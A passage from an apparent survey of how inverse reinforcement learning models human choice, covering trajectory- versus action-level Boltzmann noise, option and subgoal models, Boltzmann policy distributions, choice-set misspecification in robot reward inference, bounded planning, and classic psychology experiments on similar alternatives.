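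With noise over whole trajectories, each path has a probability of 1/3. With noise at each action, the two branches at A look equally good, so the person takes each half the time. Path 3 then gets 1/2, and paths 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. With this second kind of noise, the probabilities can also depend on the direction of travel. If the three paths arrive at B by separate roads, someone returning to A chooses among all three at one junction and takes each a third of the time.

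Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, which researchers who label word sequences call label bias. A path competes only with the paths still open at the same fork, so the best path may not be the most probable. If paths 1 and 2 are each worth half a unit more than path 3 and β is 1, the person takes path 3 38% of the time and each of the better paths only 31%.

But 1/3 each isn't obviously right either. If paths 1 and 2 are nearly identical, they are like the red bus and the blue bus, and path 3 should get about half the probability. Action-level noise produces this result by accident, because it groups trajectories that begin alike, whether or not they are similar overall. Paths 1 and 2 are just as similar on the return trip, but action-level noise doesn't group them the same way there.

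Both models can describe a person who decides one step at a time, but they differ in how that person values the rest of the journey. In the action-level model that Ziebart and colleagues use for comparison, a branch is worth as much as its best path. The trajectory model weights each branch by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all its paths, so a branch with two equally good paths is worth (ln 2)/β more than a branch with only one of them.

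An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models can rank the rewards incorrectly, however much data there is. Suppose path 3 is worth half a unit more than each of the other two, and the person chooses noisily among whole trajectories. The person still takes the branch leading to paths 1 and 2 55% of the time, because it contains two of the three paths. An observer using the action-level model sees the person choose that branch more often and concludes that it leads to a higher reward.

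*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this. An observer who uses the action-level model can get β wrong and still learn which behaviour is best, but this guarantee fails for people with trajectory-level noise, who may often take suboptimal actions. If the observer needs the person's full ranking of policies, β is the only part of the action-level model that can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion for a trajectory-level model extended to worlds with chance events.

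### Choosing among options

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people weigh up every action. Someone crossing a city, they argue, chooses between things they already know how to do, such as walking or taking a taxi, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. In BIHRL, the person has a set of options, which includes every single action, and starts option o in state s with probability

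P(o | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, o))

Q accounts for noise in the person's later choices too. Cundy and Filan make the policy within each option either deterministic or Boltzmann with a larger β, because they assume people carry out a practised routine more reliably than they choose between routines.

The observer sees the actions but not the options behind them. A driver who goes north, north and west may have made three decisions. Or the driver may have started an option that goes north twice, and then decided to turn west. The observer has to add up the probabilities of all such ways of cutting the trajectory into options:

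P(actions | θ) = Σ P(actions | cut) · P(cut | θ)

P(cut | θ) = Π [exp(β·Q(sₖ, oₖ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(sₖ, o))]

The first sum runs over the possible cuts. For each cut, P(actions | cut) is the probability that its options would produce exactly the observed actions, which is 1 if the options' policies and the world are deterministic. The product runs over the options in the cut, where oₖ is the kth option and sₖ is the state in which the person starts it. If the person has only single actions, there is only one cut, and the formula reduces to the action-level Boltzmann model.

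Cundy and Filan's procedure finds the cuts by stepping through the observed states. At each state, it finds every option that could have taken the person to some later state through exactly the observed actions. It appends each of these options to every list of options that leads up to the current state, and multiplies the probabilities. By the last state, it has a complete list of cuts.

That list can be enormous. If some option fits every stretch of the trajectory, then each point between two steps may or may not be a boundary, so a trajectory of n steps can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. That is 128 ways for eight steps and 524,288 for twenty. Cundy and Filan count the cuts in a world with a few landmarks that options can lead to. With m landmarks, each reachable from k other states, they get kᵐ cuts.

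The model doesn't actually require anyone to list the cuts, though. The probability of starting an option depends only on the current state and not on how the person got there, so a program can keep a single running total for each point in the trajectory:

F(j) = Σ F(i) · P(one option covers the steps from i to j)

Here F(j) is the total probability of all the ways to cut up the first j steps, F(0) is 1, and the sum runs over every earlier point i. The value of F at the final step is the likelihood. A trajectory of twenty steps has only 210 stretches to check.

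A harder problem is that the observer rarely knows which options a person has. Cundy and Filan average over possible sets of options, weighting each set by its prior probability. Their small grid world has 500 states and six actions, which gives 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 390 digits. Any set of these policies could be a person's options, so they allow only a short list of plausible ones. With this restriction, BIHRL still recovers the reward much better than the action-level model does.

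BIHRL also has the problem with near-copies, because it applies Luce's rule to options. If a modeller adds many slight variants of a routine to the option set, the model predicts that people will choose that routine more often.

### A detour past work

Cundy and Filan suggest that a taxi driver might reach a landmark by first driving to their workplace next door, because they know the way to work. Suppose an observer sees a driver take eight steps to a destination by way of work, including two that lead away from the destination. The observer has to work out whether the driver likes that road or took it because it was familiar.

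Suppose the driver decides step by step. If the driver has no special liking for the road, each of the six sensible steps has a probability of 0.7 and each of the two steps in the wrong direction has a probability of 0.1. If the driver likes the road, each of the eight steps has a probability of 0.7. The odds in favour of liking the road are then 0.7⁸ to 0.7⁶ · 0.1², or 49 to 1.

Now suppose the driver has a ready-made option, "go via work", that produces exactly these eight steps. The driver starts it with probability 0.3 and otherwise decides step by step, as before. The probability of the trip is 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.7⁸ if the driver likes the road and 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.7⁶ · 0.1² if not, so the odds fall to about 1.13 to 1.

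| What the observer assumes | Probability of the trip if the driver likes the road | Probability if not | Odds for liking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 0.058 | 0.001 | 49 to 1 |
| A 0.3 chance of "go via work" | 0.340 | 0.301 | 1.13 to 1 |

Starting from even odds, the first observer becomes 98% sure that the driver likes the road, and the second becomes 53% sure. If the driver makes the same trip on five mornings and decides afresh each time, the odds that the driver likes the road rise to more than 280 million to 1 for the first observer but stay below 2 to 1 for the second.

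The option matters so much because it replaces eight noisy decisions with one. Eight separate steps rarely all come out a particular way, even when each is likely, so a single decision that produces them all explains them much better. Even if the chance of the option were only 0.01, the odds would fall from 49 to about 6.

Giving the option the same probability under both hypotheses is a simplification. In BIHRL that probability depends on the reward, so a driver who likes the road would start "go via work" more often. If liking the road raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the odds would be about 2.1 to 1. The detour would be some evidence that the driver likes the road, but far weaker evidence than the observer who assumes single steps would take it to be.

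To tell whether a person takes a route out of routine or because they like it, an observer needs to see trips under varied conditions. Suppose roadworks close the usual way to work. A driver who is following a routine will go to work by another road, while a driver who likes the closed road has no reason to go near work at all. Many recordings don't include any such trips. Without them, the observer can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person has a routine for it, and if the set of options contains every possible route, the trips reveal very little about what the person likes.

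### When the stops are part of the task

Another explanation for the detour is that the driver had something to do at work. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, build their model around explanations of this kind. In the model, a person heading for a destination has a sequence of subgoals to reach on the way. Each action follows an action-level Boltzmann model whose Q measures progress towards the next subgoal in the sequence. The likelihood is the product of the action probabilities over all the steps, or 0 if the person misses a subgoal.

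Cundy and Filan note that in the subgoal model, the hierarchy belongs to the task, and the person goes to work because they need to. In BIHRL, the person imposes the hierarchy to make planning easier and may take a worse route as a result. A car that learned from the driver's detour would take that road again if it inferred a liking for the road, drive straight to the destination if it inferred a routine, and stop at work if it inferred an errand.

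Nakahashi and colleagues also allow a person to have several sequences of subgoals for the same destination, without fixing the number beforehand. They use a Dirichlet process, under which each new trip probably reuses a sequence from earlier trips, and sequences used on more trips are more likely to be reused. With their settings, after seven trips, the prior probability that the eighth will use a newly drawn sequence is only 0.2%.

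In a test of the model, 29 adults recruited online each saw eight paths through a warehouse for a given job and had to work out which lists of items the workers were collecting. Workers could also pick up extra items that required no additional steps, so passing an item didn't prove that it was on the list. The share of participants who chose each list correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions, compared with only 0.64 for a version that interpreted every path separately. When all the paths for a job included a detour to the same item, participants inferred that only this item was on the list, which matched the full model's prediction.

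So people read detours as signs of subgoals, at least when the instructions tell them that workers have lists. This is evidence about how people interpret others' actions rather than how they choose their own. Nakahashi and colleagues also note that the Dirichlet process in their choice model does not account for how efficient a sequence of subgoals is, whereas real people presumably avoid inefficient ones. BIHRL accounts for efficiency because its Boltzmann rule favours options that lead to more reward.

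### Choosing a whole policy

People cannot choose a whole trajectory when part of it depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues handle this by multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events, assuming that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. If that assumption fails, the model can predict reckless gambling. Suppose one road is worth 2 for certain, while another is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second road is worth only 1 on average, but with β equal to 1, the model predicts that the person takes it more than 99% of the time, because exp(10) is so large.

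A person can choose a policy, however, and judge it by its average reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that people do this with Boltzmann noise:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of following policy π. The main reason given for modelling people as choosing whole policies is that their mistakes are consistent. Someone who walked round an obstacle on the right this morning will probably do so again this afternoon, even if the left is slightly better. Under the trajectory model with a known reward, past actions don't help predict the next one once the current state is known. If the person is following one policy throughout, every action gives evidence about which policy it is.

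In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, which have rewards of 4, 5 and 1. The person takes route A four days in a row. For the fifth day, the trajectory model still predicts route B with probability 0.72, while the policy model predicts route A with probability 0.73.

A simple version of the model reproduces that figure. Let a policy be a fixed set of probabilities for the three routes, with J its average reward per day and β equal to 1, and give every such set equal weight before considering reward. The probability of taking route A the next day is then:

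| Days on route A so far | Trajectory model | Policy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The weight given to policies beforehand matters, as does the way a continuum of trajectories is measured. Laidlaw and Dragan control this weight with a parameter α. When α is small, most policies are nearly deterministic, so a single walk along route A is strong evidence of which route the person will take tomorrow. It is weak evidence when α is large, because most policies are then close to random. The table corresponds to an α of 1, and their main experiments use 0.2.

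Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference for future work, but the walk to work shows how much the inferences could change with the model. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether B is worth 5 and A is worth 4, or the other way round. After four days on route A, the trajectory model gives odds of about 55 to 1 that A is the better route, while the simple policy model gives 1.8 to 1. More days on route A can never raise the policy model's odds above e, or about 2.7, which is what the trajectory model gives after a single day. This is because the policy model assumes the person made only one choice, so further days only give the observer more evidence of what that choice was.

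Treating ten years of taking the same route as a single choice seems too strict, since most people reconsider now and then. An observer who assumed a single choice would infer too little about the person's preferences, while one who assumed a fresh choice every morning would infer too much. The right number of choices is presumably in between, and depends on how often people reconsider.

Computing with whole policies is difficult because a policy specifies what to do in every state. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy, and reward it both for policies that do well and for variety. In a grid world where someone goes around an obstacle to fetch apples from a tree, one number comes to control the route to the tree and another the route back. After observing a few of a person's actions, a program can estimate their numbers and predict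 what they will do next.

They then tried to predict the actions of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on a large amount of human play, although it saw only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

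This is good evidence that people's errors are consistent over time. It is weaker evidence that people choose policies by a Boltzmann rule, because the policy model adapts to each player during the game and the ordinary model can't. Another model that learned players' habits might have done as well. When Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners to play with a simulated human, the policy model again produced better partners than the Boltzmann model. But letting those partners remember the human's earlier actions made little difference. That is surprising if the policy model's main advantage is adapting to habits, though they suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

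### Newer models with several levels

The recent work closest to BIHRL is *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), which describes a robot system. The system assumes that a person first makes a Boltzmann choice among plans, such as "pick up the mug, then put it on the coaster", and then another among the exact motions that carry out the plan. Each choice has its own β. The observer doesn't know the plan, so the likelihood is again a sum over all the plans the person might have had in mind.

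Mathematically this is very close to nested logit, with plans as the nests. The value of a plan is

V(plan) = (1/β) · log(average of exp(−β·cost) over possible motions)

where a motion that fails adds nothing to the average. Nested logit has a sum where this formula has an average, so here a plan gains from having a large share of easy motions, not a large number of them. Zandonati and colleagues argue that people prefer plans they can carry out in many ways to plans that need one lucky motion. This gives a reason for the size of a cluster to matter after all. Three ways past an obstacle may be better than one if the walker might stumble, even when all three look the same on paper.

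No planner can list every plan and motion, so Zandonati and colleagues use a finite sample of plans that fit the demonstration and other plans that would have achieved the same goal. They need the other plans because a detour suggests a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available and would have been better. Their system infers a short program describing goals, their order and any constraints, rather than weights on features. With a single demonstration, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that went straight from a vision-language model's guess to a plan. Those systems didn't score how rational the demonstration was at all, so the comparison can't show how much the two levels of choice contributed.

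Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, use even more levels. A task such as making soup breaks down into subtasks and then into single actions, with a Boltzmann choice wherever a task can break down in more than one way. They infer the person's goal rather than a reward function. As in Cundy and Filan's work, there are too many explanations to sum over. Zhang, Ip and colleagues replace the sum with a single representative explanation, ideally the most probable. In the example of the detour past work, the same shortcut would keep only "go via work" under both hypotheses and give odds of 1 to 1 instead of 1.13 to 1.

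In a simulated kitchen with more than a thousand possible meals, their program did better than an older, non-probabilistic one early in the cooking. After 40% of the actions, its first guess was right 44% of the time, against 33% for the older program. After 80%, the older program was ahead, 92% to 80%.

Other researchers give each stretch of behaviour its own reward. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recovers a separate reward function for each option. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) divides demonstrations into periods with different intentions and infers a reward map for each. On this account, the driver who went past work wanted to be at work at first and later wanted something else. That may describe the trip well, but it doesn't settle whether the driver would want the car to go past work next time. BIHRL addresses that question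 because it assumes one reward function behind all the options.

To avoid guessing at people's options, a designer can also have them choose options directly when they demonstrate. In *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for learning rewards in long adversarial tasks, demonstrators choose "attack" or "defend" at each moment instead of steering directly. The observer then knows which option the person picked, but the designers chose the available options in advance.

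## A rival account: people compare single trajectories but consider few

Suppose a walker has one path on the left and three on the right, and goes left half the time. The walker may have thought of only two exact paths, one on each side, and compared those. The unit of choice would then be the single trajectory, and the behaviour would look like a choice between coarse options only because the choice set is small.

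Some evidence suggests that people consider few of their possible actions. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) points out that an almost infinite number of actions are possible at any moment, and that people don't see most of them as options. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites work by Gettys and colleagues in which individual undergraduates came up with only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. But that problem was open-ended, and it is harder to say how many ways round an obstacle a person thinks of when they can see the whole floor.

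A small choice set isn't enough to make behaviour coarse. If each of four equally good paths comes to mind with the same probability, independently of the others, a walker who takes one of them still goes left a quarter of the time. For the walker to go left half the time, thinking of one path on the right has to make them less likely to think of the other two on that side. That is plausible, since someone who has found a way round has little reason to look for another one ten centimetres away. But it brings back some of the coarseness, in which paths come to mind rather than in what people compare.

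Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give a simple version of this account in which all the randomness comes from attention. The person notices each alternative a with probability γ(a), independently of the rest, and picks the best of those they notice:

P(a) = γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b)), multiplying over every b the person likes better than a

Someone who notices nothing falls back on a default, such as staying at home, and someone who likes two alternatives equally picks between them at random. Suppose a traveller notices the train and each bus with probability 0.5 and doesn't care about the colour of a bus. The probabilities are then:

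| Traveller | Available | Train | Blue bus | Red bus | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the train | Train, blue bus | 0.50 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Prefers the train | Train, both buses | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Prefers buses | Train, blue bus | 0.25 | 0.50 | – | 0.25 |
| Prefers buses | Train, both buses | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

If the traveller prefers the train, adding the red bus doesn't reduce the train's share. Cluster choice predicts the same result, but here the traveller never groups the buses together. If the traveller prefers buses, the red bus gives them a second chance to notice one, and the train's share halves. Manzini and Mariotti conclude that the usual answer to the bus example isn't self-evident, because it depends on how people choose.

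### When the robot assumes the wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, dull-looking and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew the shopper had seen only one pack, it would learn nothing from the purchase.

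Freedman and colleagues sort such mismatches by two criteria. The first is whether the best alternative in the two sets combined was open to the person (A) or only in the robot's assumed set (B). The second is whether the robot's set is part of the person's set (1), contains all of it (2), or only overlaps with it (3). B1 is impossible, because if the robot's set is part of the person's, it contains no alternatives that the person lacks. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the robot's set, since the robot can tell that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

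To measure the effects, Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A path starts in the upper-left corner and ends when it reaches a goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps, whichever comes first. The robot is given the value of the goal but has to infer the weights on lava and on each step. They listed every path that would be best under some possible reward, and in each grid they drew six random pairs of choice sets from this list for each class. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in their own set. The robot then interpreted the demonstration twice, once using the person's set and once using its own.

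Freedman and colleagues measured the robot's uncertainty by entropy. They took the entropy of its belief based on the right set and subtracted the entropy of its belief based on the wrong one, so a positive number means overconfidence. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the belief from the wrong set instead of the right one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to lead to better behaviour.

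| Class | Best alternative open to the person? | Robot's set, compared with the person's | Typical error in confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Overlapping | Overconfident | 0.00 |
| B2 | No | Larger | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Overlapping | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

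The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst item in the robot's set. In one example, a person who dislikes both length and lava has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set includes the rejected path and some shorter ones, the robot correctly infers that lava is bad but wrongly infers that the person likes long paths. If the set omits the rejected path, and the other paths in it are all shorter with less lava, the robot wrongly infers that the person likes both length and lava. Class B2 normally prevents this because the robot's set contains everything the person turned down. But this protection fails when the person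 saw only one option and so turned nothing down, as in the peanut shopper example.

Freedman and colleagues chose these sets at random. People's choice sets don't arise that way, so the researchers tried a more realistic bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its set also includes a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrates a long path through lava, the robot infers that they rejected the path that avoided it. The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was underconfident, and the regret was 0.666. A single path that the person never considered was enough to cause this. Freedman and colleagues built the grid to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises.

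### Why regret can average to zero

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains why. It concerns two choice sets, X and Y, from which a person would give the same demonstration. G(X) is the true reward the robot then collects if it interprets the demonstration using X, and G(Y) is the same for Y. If X is the person's real set and the robot assumes Y, the regret is G(X) − G(Y). Swapping the sets reverses the sign, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

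The theorem shows only that the harm in one arrangement matches the benefit in the other, not that getting the choice set wrong is harmless. It also needs both assumptions, and real robots are likely to violate them. A robot that always assumes every trajectory was available will use a set that is too large much more often than one that is too small. The person also has to make the same choice from either set, which holds in A1 and A2 because the best alternative is in both. But the peanut shopper would presumably have bought the cheaper pack if they had noticed it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases that matter most here, where people would have chosen differently if they had considered more options.

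### Underestimating the choice set on purpose

People may also leave out a trajectory because they can't perform it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

Suppose a trajectory can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each extra 25% spilled being worth −1 or +1 to the person, and β is 1. If the person spills 75% and the robot assumes that all five trajectories were available, its probability that they want the coffee upright falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If it correctly assumes that only the 75% and 100% trajectories were available, that probability rises to 0.73.

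Jonnavittula and Losey argue that since robots will inevitably get the choice set wrong, they should err by making it too small. They prove that if people always choose the best trajectory they can, a robot whose set is too large may become certain of the wrong reward, while one whose set is too small will at worst learn nothing. The robot with the smaller set never rules out the true reward, because the best trajectory in the person's real set is also the best in any subset that contains it.

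Watching a person for a long time may not reveal everything they can do, because people who are trying to teach rarely demonstrate bad trajectories. Suppose someone can either tilt the cup, for a reward of 1, or turn it right over, for a reward of 0. If β is 5, Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations.

Their robot therefore generates the alternatives itself. For each demonstration, it creates similar trajectories that the person could have produced with small random errors, less joystick input, or steadier input. It then applies the Boltzmann model to a choice set containing only the demonstrations and these variants. If the variants spill more coffee, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright, even though every demonstration spilled some.

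In a user study, ten students each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks, using a simple joystick to control an arm with seven joints. Each task had a built-in difficulty. In the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. In another, participants had to stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle but couldn't rotate the gripper. Jonnavittula and Losey's method estimated the reward weights more accurately, and had lower regret, than either a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that used only the random errors. Participants also rated it higher (p < 0.01).

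This is good evidence that robots should allow for what people can't do, but the experimenters knew about the limitations because they had created them. The method assumes that every demonstration is close to the best the person can manage. If someone tilts a cup slightly on purpose, and the variants tilt it further, the robot may conclude that the person wanted it level. The study also provides little evidence about paths that people could take but don't think of.

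Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice, to make the robot's set too large. In their simulations, a robot with too large a set was usually underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it will be overconfident. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes and that the robot models them that way, while Freedman and colleagues' robot uses the Boltzmann model, which allows for noise. With noise, extra copies of what the person chose can make the robot less confident, and extra copies of what they rejected can make it more confident, as with crowded and sparse clusters.

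The size of the set therefore matters less than its contents. In both papers, the worst errors come from assuming that the person turned down a better option they never really had. Freedman and colleagues favour a large set partly because it probably includes the worse alternatives the person did turn down. Jonnavittula and Losey's method generates such alternatives directly.

The method also treats near-copies quite differently from a cluster model. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, take the same idea further by training a neural network to give the person's input a higher reward than slightly altered versions of it. If people choose a cluster and then pick a trajectory from it at random, comparing trajectories within that cluster gives no information about what they want. Comparing the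 input with an altered version is informative only when the alteration changes something the person cares about, such as how much coffee spills.

### When finding the path takes effort

A good path may also fail to come to mind because it is hard to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this with two stars in a maze. An agent goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but to the blue one when finding the orange star takes a longer search. The Boltzmann model can't explain the switch if the orange star is worth as much as before and the walk to it is just as good. In their model, the agent plans with a limited budget b, such as the number of steps it looks ahead, and the observer sums over the possible budgets:

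P(a | s, θ) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, θ, b)

This is practical for planning methods that improve their answer step by step, because computing the answer for the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

In simulated mazes with five exits, the model predicted 44% of an agent's next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But Jacob and colleagues generated those moves with their own model, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions hold. The gains on human data were small or absent. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, while a model that varied a different setting of the same search predicted 43.77%. In a game where one player describes a colour and another identifies it, the model was slightly better than a Boltzmann version when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and worse when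 they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

The budgets seem to measure something real, since they were larger for stronger chess players and in games with more time per move. But the chess model assumed that players want to win, so it can't show whether allowing for limited planning changes an inferred reward.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, provide some evidence on that question. They inferred rewards from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway, and let the distance people plan ahead vary with the situation. Their method correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A version that fixed foresight within each episode reached only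 62% and 68%, so part of the gain came from letting foresight vary from moment to moment.

The inferred rewards changed much less. Their correlations with the standard method's rewards were 0.75 and 0.86, close to the correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 between separate runs of the new method. So in these tasks, a better model of planning improved the predictions but led to nearly the same reward. Generalising from two road simulations would be risky, though, and the peanut example shows that the reward can change completely when people overlook the best alternative.

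Overlooking something can also look the same as not caring about it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider drivers who leave some objects out of their plans. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may be happy to take the risk or may have planned as if the ice weren't there. In their model, a driver tends to attend to a small set of objects that is good enough for planning, but may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. Using 1,000 simulated drivers, they estimated these habits reasonably well for traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because parked cars are so dangerous that drivers attend to them whatever their habits. They assumed the observer already knew the reward. An observer who has to infer both the reward and what the driver noticed has a harder problem, and may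 need to see what the driver does after passing a sign that warns of ice.

### Telling the accounts apart

The same approach can separate this account from cluster choice. The experimenter adds near-copies of a path and makes certain that the person notices them, for example by asking them to trace every path with a finger before choosing. Suppose again that there is one path on the left and three on the right, all equally good. The predicted probability of going left is:

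| Account | If only one path per side would come to mind unprompted | After the person has noticed all four |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among clusters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comparison of the few single paths that come to mind | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Boltzmann model over all four paths | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This works only if the paths are about equally good. If the person clearly prefers the left path, extra paths on the right make little difference under the first two accounts, as with the traveller who prefers the train. The experimenter should also draw as much attention to the left path as to the others, or people may choose the right more often simply because it is more prominent.

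Another test is to point out an alternative of a different kind. If the peanut shopper switches to the cheaper pack after someone mentions it, they had probably overlooked it, since the reminder should change nothing for a shopper who had already weighed up both kinds of pack. To test for limits on ability or planning, the experimenter can provide a better joystick or more time. The demonstrations should then improve even though the person still wants the same thing.

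Such tests need an independent check on what people notice. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention to each alternative can depend on what else is available, their model can fit any pattern of choices in which every alternative has some chance of being picked, whatever the person's preferences. Even the test with four paths could be ambiguous. If people went left 37% of the time, that would fit both nested logit with a λ of 0.5 and a group in which half compared all four paths and half overlooked the copies.

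## Choice experiments with near-duplicate alternatives

In 1971, long before roboticists took up the question, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James Greeno published an experiment on how people choose among similar alternatives. They asked 234 students which of two famous people they would rather talk to for an hour. The famous people were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, and the students chose one person from each of the 36 possible pairs.

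Rumelhart and Greeno compared Luce's rule with one that Frank Restle had proposed in the early 1960s. On Restle's account, each alternative is a bundle of valued aspects, and anything two alternatives have in common drops out of the choice between them. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the rule in this form:

P(A | {A, B}) = v(A only) / [v(A only) + v(B only)]

Here v(A only) is the total value of the aspects that A has and B lacks.

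Suppose one politician is worth 8 to a student and another is worth 7, and 6 of each value comes from aspects they share, such as knowing what goes on inside a government. A film star is worth 8 and has nothing in common with either. Both rules give the first politician a 0.50 probability of being chosen over the film star, and the second 0.47. Between the two politicians, Luce's rule gives the first a probability of 0.53, while Restle's gives 0.67. If Restle is right, people choose more decisively between similar alternatives than Luce's rule would predict from their other choices. The students did, and Restle's rule fitted their choices better.

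Nested logit also predicts this when λ is below 1, because people then choose more reliably within a nest than between nests. LESS doesn't, because if two neighbouring paths have about the same density, the odds between them are about the same as in the Boltzmann model.

The students chose only from pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone adds a near-copy. A rule can work for pairs and still get this wrong. The lecture slides extend Restle's rule to larger sets with a tournament, in which the winner of one pair faces the next alternative. Suppose a traveller likes the train and the bus equally, and the first pair is drawn at random. If the first pair is the red bus and the blue bus, the train has to win only once, so its chance is 1/2. If the train is in the first pair, it has to beat both buses, so its chance is 1/4. On average the train wins 1/3 of the time, the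 same answer that made people doubt Luce's rule.

Amos Tversky's 1972 theory, elimination by aspects, handles the buses better. The person picks an aspect, discards every alternative that lacks it, and repeats this until only one is left. In the encyclopedia entry *Elimination by aspects*, a traveller choosing a hotel first rules out those with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and then compares guest reviews. In Tversky's version, the person picks aspects at random, but is more likely to pick the more valuable ones. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" 2, and colour hardly matters, the traveller takes the train about 40% of the time whether there is one bus or three.

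The attribute rule behind LESS and elimination by aspects give the same answer here, but they differ when one alternative has everything another has and more. In the earlier example of airlines r and s, the attribute rule gives s a probability of 1/4, even though r flies to the same city as s and to a second one. Under elimination by aspects, the traveller never picks s, because they eventually consider the second city and rule s out.

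Tversky tested Luce's rule with sets of three alternatives, two similar and one different. When people chose among gambles or college applicants, they picked the different one more often than Luce's rule predicted from the pairs, as expected if the similar two mainly take choices from each other. When they judged patterns of dots, Luce's rule fit well. Similarity therefore seems to matter more in some tasks than in others, and none of these experiments tested choices among movements. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews the evidence on independence and several other consistency principles, and argues that many of the violations are related.

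### Regrouping the same alternatives

Researchers can also study the unit of choice by keeping the alternatives fixed and changing how they are grouped. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that the grouping changes what people choose, an effect they call partition dependence.

In their first study, graduate students divided a university's financial aid budget among families in six income brackets. For some students, five of the brackets covered incomes up to $75,000 and one covered everything above. For the others, one bracket covered incomes up to $75,000 and five covered everything above. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the study with 121 people at another university,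 where financial aid had recently been a subject of protest. The share of the budget that went to families earning up to $75,000 was:

| | Five brackets up to $75,000 | One bracket up to $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Xing and colleagues | 94.7% | 49.4% |
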